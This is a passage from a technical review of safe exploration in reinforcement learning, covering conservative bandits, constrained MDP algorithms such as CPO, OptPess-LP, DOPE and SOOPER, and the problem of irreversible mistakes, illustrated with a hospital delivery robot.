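The stricter condition of Li and colleagues requires every policy to be worth at least $F$ in its own episode, so the robot cannot use the surplus from a thousand good trips to offset one trip under a policy worth less than $F$. It can still explore by mixing a little of an uncertain policy into the baseline.

The simplest mixture chooses one policy at random at the start of each episode. Suppose again that the baseline is worth 0.5, the floor is 0.45 and an untried policy may be worth nothing. The agent can run the untried policy with a probability of at most one tenth, because running the baseline the other nine tenths of the time is just enough to give an expected value of 0.45. The robot could try the locked passage on at most a fifth of its trips for the same reason. The agent explores at the same rate as it would with one trial after every nine baseline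 rounds, but it doesn't have to complete those rounds before its first trial.

Li and colleagues call their algorithm of this kind *EpsMix*. They acknowledge that the mixture as a whole meets the floor but the policy the agent ends up running may not. In the example, one episode in ten uses a policy that may be worth nothing.

Their main algorithm, *StepMix*, builds a series of candidate policies, each of which follows the baseline for the first $h$ steps of an episode and an optimistic policy for the rest. It calculates a lower confidence bound $\underline{V}_h$ on the value of each candidate and finds the smallest $h$ for which this bound reaches the floor.

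Suppose a trip has four steps, the floor is 60, and the lower bounds are as follows:

| Baseline steps before switching | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on value | 20 | 35 | 50 | 70 | 75 |

The robot can safely follow the baseline for three steps and then switch, but switching after two steps may be too early. StepMix gives the earlier switch the probability

$$\rho = \frac{\underline{V}_h - F}{\underline{V}_h - \underline{V}_{h-1}} = \frac{70-60}{70-50} = 0.5.$$

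The robot therefore follows the baseline for two steps, chooses between the baseline and the optimistic policy with equal probability at the third, and follows the optimistic policy at the fourth. The lower bound for this mixture is 60. As the robot collects more data, the lower bounds rise and it can switch earlier. If even the baseline's lower bound is below the floor, as it may be at the start, StepMix runs the baseline anyway.

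StepMix doesn't entirely remove the weakness of EpsMix. When the random choice favours the earlier switch, the rest of the trip follows a policy with a lower bound of only 50. The risk is larger but less frequent with EpsMix, which would run the fully optimistic policy, with a lower bound of 20, on 27% of trips.

Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on small random problems with five states, five actions and three steps. Over ten runs per setting, both reached the optimal policy without breaking the floor, while an unrestricted algorithm broke it in early episodes. A higher floor delayed learning, and a better baseline improved performance throughout. They compared the two with OptPess-LP, an algorithm designed for separate cost limits, which kept to the floor by using the baseline policy throughout.

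An agent that can change its actions by small amounts, such as a doctor adjusting a dose, can mix the actions themselves. This isn't possible for a robot choosing between passages. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) requires the expected reward of every action to be at least $1-\alpha$ of the baseline's. Its learner starts by adding a small random change to the baseline action. When rewards are linear, moving a tenth of the way from an action worth 0.5 towards one worth 0 gives 0.45, so a 10% allowance again permits a move of one tenth.

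Lin and Moothedath's learner handles many related tasks together, so that data from one task help with the others. It consistently met the performance floor in tests on artificial data and a public set of film ratings. Their analysis assumes that the baseline's reward is known and that the actions follow a bell-shaped distribution. They acknowledge that the assumption about the actions is restrictive after the first phase of learning.

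### A real car with a baseline driver

Dey and colleagues tried a less formal method on a remote-controlled car with a camera. At every moment, the baseline controller and the learner each produce an action. The learner gets control only when its uncertainty is fairly low and its action is close enough to the baseline's. The algorithm adds up the differences between their actions over several steps, because small steering errors can accumulate and take the car off the road.

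When the baseline takes over, the learner trains on what happened. It also trains on an invented record in which its own rejected action led to the same result but earned less reward:

$$r' = r - |r|\left(1 - e^{-\lVert a_b - a \rVert/\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $a_b$ is the baseline's action, $a$ is the rejected action and $\sigma^2$ sets how precisely the learner must imitate the baseline. The penalty is zero if the two actions are the same and grows with the distance between them. The learner therefore begins by imitating the baseline and gradually takes over from it.

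The baseline drove a lap in 13.5 seconds. After 45 minutes of training, the average lap took 9.4 seconds, 30% less. Dey and colleagues also added up the shortfalls in reward against the baseline during training, ignoring gains so that a fast stretch could not cancel a slow one. The total was about 400 times smaller than for the same learning algorithm without the baseline.

This evidence from real hardware is encouraging, but it isn't a guarantee. Dey and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that no limit on the loss is possible without assumptions about the environment. Their rule measures the distance between actions, not outcomes, and a small difference in steering beside a wall can greatly change the outcome.

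In their simulation of a two-legged robot learning to walk, 16,616 of the total loss of 16,814 came after the learner had taken full control from the baseline. The total loss was still about half that of the best rival method. In a driving simulator, where the baseline had learned from an expert human driver, the learner never did better than the baseline.

### Learning from comparisons

Sometimes the learner has no numerical rewards to add up. People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score each one, and developers use such comparisons to train language models. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) extends the baseline guarantee to this case. In each round, the learner shows a user two items and finds out only which one the user prefers.

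The usual budget test fails here because comparisons provide information about differences in value but not the values themselves. In the standard model, users prefer an answer worth 5 over one worth 4 in 73% of comparisons, and they prefer an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 just as often. Deb and colleagues prove that a learner using the usual test unchanged can lose value at a constant rate forever, even if it is given the baseline's exact value.

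They therefore define the score $s(x)$ of an item as its probability of beating the best item available, so the best item itself scores ½. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the items shown in round $i$ and $b_i$ is the baseline's choice, the condition is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \max\{s(x_i), s(y_i)\} \ge (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t} s(b_i) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

When the learner falls back on the baseline, it can safely show any pair that includes the baseline's item, because only the better item in the pair counts. It can therefore choose the other item for the information it provides. Showing the baseline's item against itself would also be safe, but the user's choice would be random and the learner would learn nothing from it.

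Suppose the baseline's item scores 0.4 and the permitted shortfall is 5%. Each fallback round adds at least 0.02 to the budget. For any other pair, the learner calculates the most, $c$, that the two items' average value can fall below the best, so the better item scores at least $\tfrac12 - c/4$. A pair with $c = 1$ could use $0.38 - 0.25 = 0.13$ of the budget, so the learner needs seven fallback rounds before trying it. A pair with $c$ below 0.48 uses none of the budget.

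In simulations of 10,000 rounds with a 5% limit, an unrestricted learner's average total fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the floor for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative learner's average total never fell below 99% of the baseline's. Its regret was 1.39 times the unrestricted learner's, while always showing the baseline's item produced 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret. Deb and colleagues had tuned the algorithms beyond what their proofs allow, so these results are evidence of safety in practice but don't test the theorem.

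Counting only the better item makes the floor easier to meet, but every user could then see one good answer and one terrible one. The condition also applies to a running total, and Deb and colleagues leave to future work a version that protects every pair.

### When nobody knows what the baseline earns

Many of these methods assume that the baseline's performance is known, on the grounds that the organisation has used the policy for years. An underestimate can undermine the guarantee. If Zonlex thinks its page earns 0.5 but it actually earns 0.7, the learner can show every visitor a page that earns 0.5, although the true floor is 0.63. An overestimate is less dangerous, since it mainly makes the learner more cautious.

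The usual solution is to estimate the baseline's value while learning and use the upper end of its confidence interval in the test. In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, this worsened Conservative UCB's performance relatively little. Li and colleagues learn the baseline policy itself from recorded episodes. With 5,000 or 8,000 episodes, StepMix performed about as well as it did when given the policy.

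However, testing the lower end of one interval against the upper end of another can be far too strict. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, shows this with an action identical to the baseline. Suppose that both are worth between 0.4 and 0.6 and the permitted shortfall is 10%. The usual test gives

$$0.4 - 0.9 \times 0.6 = -0.14,$$

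so it charges the budget for an action that can't possibly do worse than the baseline. The true difference is $\mu - 0.9\mu = 0.1\mu$, which is at least 0.04. Cheng therefore calculates a single bound on the difference, so that uncertainty shared by the two actions cancels out.

Cheng compared the tests in simulations of 200 rounds with a 5% shortfall, after 20 earlier observations. When the earlier observations covered a variety of actions, the learner fell back on the baseline in 88.2% of rounds with separate bounds and 19.4% with the single bound. When they all came from the baseline, the single bound only reduced this from 94.1% to 91.8%, because the learner finds out little about other actions by watching the baseline, and the pessimistic estimates from early rounds stay in the budget. Re-evaluating all past decisions with the latest data cut the share of rounds spent on the baseline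 to 12.1% in this case and 0.5% in the varied case.

No version with a safety test fell below the performance floor in any of the 36 settings. The simulations were small, though, and gave the learner the correct form of the reward and the correct noise level.

### When the baseline is poor

If a hospital's current robot scores 30 and the permitted shortfall is 10%, the learner meets its guarantee by scoring 27. "No worse than the current system" may reassure people who don't know how bad that system is, so the guarantee means little without the current system's score.

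A poor baseline may also do harm that the reward doesn't measure. If the current robot hits someone once a month and loses no reward for it, a learner can earn just as much reward while hitting people every week.

Raising the floor above the baseline's own performance doesn't work either, because the learner then has no acceptable policy to fall back on.

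## The view that only harm needs a strict limit

A hospital whose robot performs poorly has little reason to protect the robot's current performance. It might accept late medicines for a few weeks in return for a much better robot, but not more collisions. Researchers who take this view set a strict limit on harm and let the reward fall while the agent learns.

### Why harm gets its own limit

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that "suboptimality during learning is tolerable", whereas safety has to hold in every episode. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble a new product. A clumsy arm wastes time that the factory can make up later, but one that swings too far can break itself, wreck the machinery around it or injure someone.

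A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Suppose the main corridor scores 75 and causes no collisions, while a route through the waiting room scores 95 and causes 0.5 collisions per trip on average. With a penalty of 30 points per collision, the waiting room route is still worth 80, so the robot will use it on every trip. Only a penalty above 40 prevents this, and the designer can't work out that figure without knowing both routes' scores, whereas the hospital can set a limit of 0.1 collisions per trip without knowing either.

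Wendl and colleagues add that a separate limit stops an agent from earning high rewards through harmful behaviour, but this is true only of harm that the cost function measures. If it counts collisions but not blocked fire doors, the robot can still block fire doors to save time.

### The constrained decision process

A *constrained Markov decision process* is an ordinary decision process with a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ added to it. Let $V_r^{\pi}$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $V_c^{\pi}$ its expected total cost. The problem is then

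$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le d.$$

There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

An ordinary decision process always has a best policy that involves no randomness. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) points out that once there is a limit, the best policy may have to be random. For example, the hospital robot scores 75 if it always takes the corridor, and it breaks the limit of 0.1 collisions per trip if it always takes the waiting room. If it picks the waiting room at random on one trip in five, it causes exactly 0.1 collisions per trip and scores 79.

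This definition describes only the policy that the agent should end up with. To protect people during learning as well, every policy $\pi_k$ along the way must meet the limit:

$$\Pr\left[\,V_c^{\pi_k} \le d \ \text{ for all } k = 1,\dots,K\,\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The formula has the same form as Li and colleagues' floor, with cost in place of reward. It also has the same weakness, since it limits only *expected* cost.

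### Turning a reward floor into a cost limit

The resemblance is exact enough that a reward floor is a special case of a cost limit. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode has $H$ steps. Define the cost of a step as the reward it failed to earn, $c = 1 - r$. Over a whole episode,

$$V_c^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}(1 - r_h)\right] = H - V_r^{\pi}.$$

So $V_r^{\pi} \ge F$ holds exactly when $V_c^{\pi} \le H - F$. For a trip of 20 steps and a floor of 12, the cost limit is 8. A policy with a value of 15 has a cost of 5 and passes, while one with a value of 11 has a cost of 9 and fails.

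Any algorithm that keeps expected cost within a limit in every episode can therefore keep expected reward above a floor in every episode. This is why Li and colleagues could test StepMix against OptPess-LP, an algorithm designed to limit cost. An algorithm that only keeps reward above a floor can't generally be used to limit cost, because costs such as collisions may have nothing to do with reward.

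The mathematics therefore doesn't determine what deserves a strict limit, because the same algorithms can keep harm below a maximum or reward above a minimum. People who want to limit only harm and people who want to protect the reward disagree about which losses a user can accept. Both still need an algorithm that keeps the limit while it learns, and many well-known ones don't.

### Limits that hold approximately or only in the end

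*Primal-dual* training treats the limit as a price. The agent maximises reward minus a price $\lambda$ on cost, while the algorithm adjusts the price:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi} - \lambda\left(V_c^{\pi} - d\right).$$

When a policy costs more than $d$ the price goes up, and when it costs less the price comes down.

Suppose the hospital robot already knows how both routes score, the penalty per collision starts at 0, and after each round the penalty changes by ten times the difference between collisions per trip and the limit. The waiting room causes 0.5 collisions per trip against a limit of 0.1, so the penalty rises by 4 per round. The robot keeps choosing the waiting room until the penalty passes 40, which takes 11 rounds. Then it switches to the corridor, and the penalty falls by 1 per round until the waiting room looks worthwhile again. From then on, the robot uses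 the waiting room in one round out of five. This averages exactly 0.1 collisions per trip, but in each waiting-room round the robot follows a policy that causes five times the permitted number of collisions.

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues) therefore calls the resulting policy "only safe asymptotically". Some methods in this family have a proven bound on the total excess cost. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists five earlier algorithms, some of them primal-dual, whose bound grows with $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound allows ten times as much excess cost.

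*Constrained policy optimization* (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, controls each update of the policy and works with neural networks. It uses data from the current policy $\pi_k$ to estimate how a slightly different policy would change reward and cost. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost meets the limit. The new policy must also stay close to $\pi_k$, because the estimate is reliable only for similar policies. To ensure this, CPO keeps the average *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, at or below a small number $\kappa$.

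The estimate can still be wrong, so the new policy can break the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that

$$V_c^{\pi_{k+1}} \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected long-run cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. With $\kappa = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the permitted excess is 140. If no step can cost more than 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing.

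Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably never breaks the limit, as long as the starting policy meets it. But its steps are too small to be useful when $\gamma$ is close to 1, so they developed CPO as a practical approximation. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, notes that CPO also bounds how far performance can drop at each update. The bound allows another drop at the next update, so it doesn't set a floor on performance.

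Later researchers interpret this result in opposite ways. Chow and colleagues describe CPO's policy as safe during training, while *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists CPO among the algorithms that "ensure safety only at convergence". The theorem doesn't fully support either description, because it limits the damage from one update, but the limit is often too loose to matter.

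In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that violations also occur because agents underestimate costs. They compared the costs that CPO and a primal-dual method predicted during training with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy, and both methods consistently predicted too little. An agent that looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost tends to pick one whose cost it has underestimated. If two actions each cost 5 and each estimate is off by 1 in a random direction, the lower of the two estimates averages 4.5. They counter this by adding an extra cost near states that caused harm before, which greatly reduced violations in simulation.

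Chow and colleagues tried to avoid violations by starting from a baseline policy that already meets the limit. Suppose it costs 4 over an average trip of 20 steps and the limit is 10. The spare 6 units allow an extra 0.3 per step. With this allowance included, the baseline's expected future costs give a function $L(s)$, which is 10 at the start of the trip and falls as the trip goes on. The new policy may choose any action probabilities in state $s$ that satisfy

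$$c(s) + \mathbb{E}\left[L(s')\right] \le L(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If this holds in every state, the whole trip costs at most 10 on average. The algorithm then treats the new policy as the baseline and repeats the process.

When the transition probabilities are known, every policy in this sequence meets the limit and earns at least as much reward as the one before, so the reward never falls below the baseline's. These guarantees are no longer certain when the learner has to estimate $L$ from data.

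### Limits that hold in every episode

Liu and colleagues showed with their algorithm, OptPess-LP, that a learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities can meet the limit in every episode and still learn well if it starts with a policy whose cost $c_0$ is known and strictly below $d$.

Before each episode, OptPess-LP estimates all rewards, costs and transition probabilities from past data. It raises the estimated reward of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration, but it raises their estimated cost too:

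$$\bar{c}(s,a) = \hat{c}(s,a) + (1 + H|\mathcal{S}|)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the average observed cost, $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action at that step of the episode, and $Z$ is a logarithmic term. Among the policies that meet the limit at these inflated costs, OptPess-LP runs the one with the highest optimistic reward. At the start, even the known safe policy's inflated cost may exceed the limit, so the algorithm runs that policy until its inflated cost falls below $(d + c_0)/2$. With a limit of 10 and a safe policy that costs 4, the algorithm can try other policies once the inflated cost is below 7.

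With probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy ever breaks the limit, and for large $K$ the regret grows in proportion to

$$\frac{H^3}{d - c_0}\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|^3|\mathcal{A}|K},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues also treat the case where a safe policy exists but nobody knows one. A second algorithm then keeps the total excess cost below a constant that doesn't grow with $K$. The total allows cheap episodes to offset expensive ones, so it can be zero even though some episodes broke the limit.

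Liu and colleagues reported no experiments. When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, it stayed within the limit but ran the safe policy for very long stretches. One test was a media-streaming task with 21 buffer levels, two service speeds and ten steps per episode. The learner had to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast service for at most five steps per episode on average. The safe policy used it for one. OptPess-LP can leave the safe policy only when that policy's inflated cost is below 3. Under the formula above, with $\delta = 0.05$ and a planned run of 100 million episodes, reaching that point takes at least 37 million episodes.

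DOPE, the algorithm of Bura and colleagues, adds a second kind of optimism. It plans with the most favourable set of transition probabilities that fits the data, which makes unexplored actions look more attractive. Because this favourable model could make a harmful policy look harmless, DOPE raises its estimates of harm by enough to cover the largest possible difference between the favourable model and the true one. The increase is smaller for transitions whose outcome is nearly certain.

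DOPE also runs the safe policy for an initial period, and every policy it uses is safe with probability at least $1-5\delta$. Its regret bound is smaller than that of OptPess-LP by a factor of $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}$. Over 20 runs of each test, DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke the limit, while an algorithm without a pessimistic cost estimate broke it by a wide margin. DOPE left the safe policy much sooner than OptPess-LP and had far lower regret. But the test problems were small, and both algorithms need a table of every state and action.

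Both regret bounds become very large when the known policy is only just safe, because they divide by its margin $m = d - c_0$. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, observed that a much safer policy may exist even if nobody knows it at the start. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for such a policy without breaking the limit, and then uses it as the new baseline. If $m^{*}$ is the largest margin that any policy can achieve, regret grows as

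$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{m^{*}} + \frac{1}{m\,m^{*}},$$

leaving out logarithms and the size of the problem. They also prove that no algorithm that keeps the limit can improve on this dependence.

Suppose the limit on harm is 10, the known policy causes 9.9 and the most cautious policy causes 5. Then $m = 0.1$ and $m^{*} = 5$. With $K = 10{,}000$ episodes, $\sqrt{K}/m$ is 1,000, while the new expression is 22. The result also holds when rewards change arbitrarily between episodes.

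To stay safe, MA-OPS randomly chooses between the baseline and a new policy before each episode, as EpsMix does. The mixture meets the limit on average, but the policy that runs in a given episode may not.

### How SOOPER decides when to step back

SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, extends the protection of every episode to machines that move continuously. It needs a cautious but safe *fallback policy*, which can come from a simulator or recorded data.

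After each episode, SOOPER fits a model to all the data so far. The model predicts the next state and bounds the error of each prediction. SOOPER then uses the model to compute $Q(s,a)$, a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the fallback policy. The estimate adds a penalty wherever the model's predictions are uncertain.

On the real machine, the learner proposes an action $a_t$ at each step $t$. The machine carries it out only if

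$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^{i}c(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^{t}Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

Otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action. Suppose the limit is 10, there is no discounting, and the trip's cost so far is 6. If the estimate for the proposed action is 3.5, the total is 9.5 and the robot takes that action. If the estimate is 4.5, the total is 10.5 and the fallback policy takes over.

The test works because the estimate already includes the retreat. After the robot takes the 3.5 action, the fallback policy can finish the trip from wherever the robot ends up, and the expected total stays below 10. The robot can therefore enter places that the fallback policy would avoid, as long as it can get out without pushing the expected total over the limit.

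SOOPER trains the learner inside the model, where accidents do no harm. A simulated trip ends as soon as the fallback policy would take over, and the learner's reward for the switch is a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn from there. If the estimate is 40 points, the learner learns to avoid the switch when it can safely earn more than 40 itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain, so the next real trip provides useful data. As the model improves, the estimates of cost fall and the learner keeps control for longer.

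Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They assume that:

- random disturbances follow a bell curve;
- the machine's dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, at rates with known limits;
- the dynamics belong to a known class of functions and have a known bound on their complexity;
- the model's error bounds are correct;
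- the fallback policy meets the limit under every model that is plausible at the start, and from any state it costs no more than the best policy does.

Under the same assumptions, regret over $N$ episodes grows no faster than $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data could still reveal about the dynamics and grows with $N$. The average regret per episode shrinks to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about $N^{1/7}$. That condition is reasonable for very smooth dynamics but not for all dynamics.

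Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback policy came from a simulator. In five runs with different random seeds, the final policy earned roughly twice the fallback policy's reward, and measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training. The experiment used the disagreement among a group of neural networks as the error bound. Nobody has proved that such bounds are correct, so the result supports the method more than the theorem.

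### Testing a policy in many sampled models

Vignola and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SOOPER, argue that penalties for uncertainty can make a learner too cautious. Their method, published in May 2026, draws several random models that fit what the agent knows and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly tighter limit in all of them. Suppose the limit on harm is 10, the tighter limit is 9.5, and a policy's predicted harm in four models is 6, 7, 8 and 9.8. The method rejects the policy because 9.8 is above 9.5, even though the average is only 7.7.

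If there are enough models, at least one will probably be very close to the real machine, and the tighter limit covers the remaining difference. With a 5% chance of failure and moderate values for the other constants, the formula requires about 24,000 models for a proof when the machine has 6 state variables, and nearly 200 million when it has 12. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer models were enough in practice.

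The method also replaces SOOPER's exploration bonus, which needs tuning because the agent explores irrelevant places if the bonus is too large and learns too little if it is too small. Vignola and colleagues require each policy to visit a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the best predicted reward already does so, the agent follows it. Training stops when no safe policy can meet the requirement, because there is little left to learn.

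The method kept a real race car safe in three repetitions and improved on the starting policy. A version that checked only the average prediction caused higher costs during training. But the theorem on reward covers only the final policy, and compares it only with policies the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. Unlike SOOPER's regret bound, the theorem doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses during training.

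### Harmless and useless

A cost limit, like a shield against collisions, doesn't make the agent do its task. For example, a robot that never leaves the pharmacy meets every limit on collisions.

Real algorithms can fail in a similar way. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route had a cost of 2, or 20 when a guard was present, and the long route always had a cost of 4. The agents had to keep the average cost of their worst 5% of episodes within 5, so only the long route was acceptable. An existing cautious algorithm found the long route in six runs out of ten when the guard appeared 15% of the time, but in only three out of ten when the guard appeared 10% of the time. McCarthy and colleagues show the algorithm settling on a policy that takes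 neither route, and they attribute this to it overestimating the long route's cost.

Their own algorithm more readily tries actions with uncertain costs. It found the long route in ten and eight runs, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee safety during learning. Neither algorithm was proven safe in every episode, so the experiment shows only that caution about cost can stop an agent from learning its task. OptPess-LP is more relevant evidence because it has such a proof and still kept a mediocre policy for most of its tests.

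Some earlier algorithms are designed to explore without regard to reward before they start on the task. Wendl and colleagues criticise these algorithms, whose proofs cover only the final policy and allow "arbitrarily poor performance during exploration".

### What a regret bound adds

Wendl and colleagues address this problem with a regret bound, which they describe as "a guarantee of good performance during learning". An agent that stayed in the pharmacy forever would lose the same amount on every trip, so its regret would grow in proportion to $N$, which the bound rules out.

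The reply works against permanent failure, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum for each episode. Suppose the best safe policy scores 100, the ward needs 60, and a theorem limits regret to $200\sqrt{N}$. Over 10,000 trips, the total loss is at most 20,000 points, or 2 per trip on average. No safe policy can beat the best one, so good trips can't offset bad ones. Each trip below 60 loses more than 40 points, so there can be at most 500 of them. At 20 trips a day, the ward could still go 25 days without acceptable service, and the bound allows those days to be consecutive.

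Regret also compares the agent only with the best policy that meets the limit. If the limit is zero and the corridor is so crowded that every delivery risks a collision, the best permitted policy may be to stay in the pharmacy, in which case a robot that stays there has zero regret.

A hospital that can't accept this can set two limits, one on collisions and one on lost reward. MA-OPS allows several costs, so it can enforce both. It would need a starting policy that is strictly within both limits, and $m$ would be the smaller of that policy's two margins. A robot that is well within the collision limit but only just within the reward limit would then have to learn as cautiously as one that is only just within the collision limit.

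## What must be known before learning starts

Every method so far relies on something people supply before learning starts, such as a simulator, a list of dangerous states or a policy that already works. Researchers disagree about which of these it is reasonable to require, but every learner needs at least one of them.

### Two buildings that look the same

Suppose the hospital robot scores 75 on trips through the main corridor, the performance floor is 60, and the robot has never used the building's goods lift. In building A the lift is a shortcut, and trips that use it score 95. In building B the lift is faulty and wrecks the robot, so every trip from then on scores 0.

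Until the robot enters the lift, everything it observes is equally likely in both buildings. The probability $p$ that it ever enters the lift is therefore the same in both. Entering breaks the guarantee in building B, so a high-probability guarantee requires $p \le \delta$. But then the robot in building A almost never finds the shortcut. With $\delta = 0.01$, its expected regret over 1,000 trips in building A is at least

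$$(1-\delta) \times 1{,}000 \times (95-75) = 19{,}800.$$

A robot that never tried anything new would have a regret of 20,000.

Randomising doesn't help here because the damage from the lift is permanent. The robot could try a locked door on a fifth of its trips because each trip started afresh. But if it has a 1% chance of entering the lift on each trip, it has a 95% chance of being wrecked within 300 trips.

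This robot knows in advance that the corridor is safe, but the agent described by Kosoy (2019) in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* doesn't know which of its two actions is safe. In one environment, one action earns 1 point at every step and the other leads to a state that earns nothing forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. However the agent chooses its first action, it has at least a 50% chance of getting stuck in the state that earns nothing in one of the two environments. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

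Most theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some researchers assume that the environment resets after each episode, or that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from the state it has reached. By that measure, a wrecked robot accumulates no further regret, since no policy could do better with it. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in this sense, across sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

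### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a theorem about this tendency. It concerns agents that are *asymptotically optimal* in every environment that a computer program could simulate. In the strong version, the gap

$$V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)$$

must shrink to zero with probability 1. Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, and the two values measure future reward from that point on. An agent in a trap therefore only has to do as well as anyone could inside the trap.

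The theorem applies to any event, including the agent's destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that from some time on the agent never gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can't destroy itself has lost most of its abilities.

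To see why, suppose the agent has used the lift ten times and then never uses it again. There is a possible environment, identical to the real one so far, in which the eleventh ride brings the maximum reward forever. The agent would do badly in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies to every later ride and to any other course of action that remains available. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every such course of action, including the lift, infinitely often. If each ride has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ rides is $0.99^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

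The proof needs one assumption about the real environment, which is that nothing the agent can do earns nearly the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this "No Heaven". Without it, the agent could reach a state where it earns that much forever and stop exploring, because nothing could be better. They add that the conclusion holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

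The theorem shows that asymptotic optimality across all these environments is the wrong goal in a dangerous world. It doesn't apply to every learner, because an agent that gives up this goal can stop exploring. One of the three authors made a similar choice as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough and sensibly didn't test it.

Cohen and colleagues also describe an agent that weighs each experiment by its chance of success. A safe action always earns 0.5. A second action earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to that step never coming. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59 on average, so the agent should explore. If the action fails at step 100, the probability that it will never earn anything rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up and may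 miss a large reward.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let the agent explore as long as it can probably get home. They imagine that someone may recall the agent at a random time $T$. An exploration policy is acceptable if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\Pr\left[\text{the agent gets home from } s_T \text{ by following } \pi_r\right] \ge q,$$

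where $q$ is a level that the user chooses, such as 0.98. The probability covers both luck and the agent's uncertainty about the environment.

The agent must know which actions lead back to safety, not just that a way back exists. If a robot knows that one of two doors leads home and the other leads to the stairwell, but not which is which, it may still fall down the stairs. The agent also can't plan with an average of the possible environments. Suppose a door is equally likely to be always open or always locked. A robot that plans with the average treats the door as opening half the time, so it expects to get through after a few tries, but it has a 50% chance of being stuck for good.

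Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check, but it rules out some safe policies.

They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so a crater could trap it. They measured how much uncertainty about the terrain (its entropy) the rover removed in 15,000 steps:

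| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. The safety requirement therefore increased learning in this case, although a looser requirement allowed more learning than a stricter one.

However, the rover started with a height map made from orbit, accurate to about 25 centimetres, and it could measure slopes from a distance. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that safe exploration depends on learning about places before visiting them. Being able to return also doesn't guarantee minimum performance, since a rover can return having achieved nothing. They note that a minimum expected reward could be added as a further constraint.

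### Smoothness

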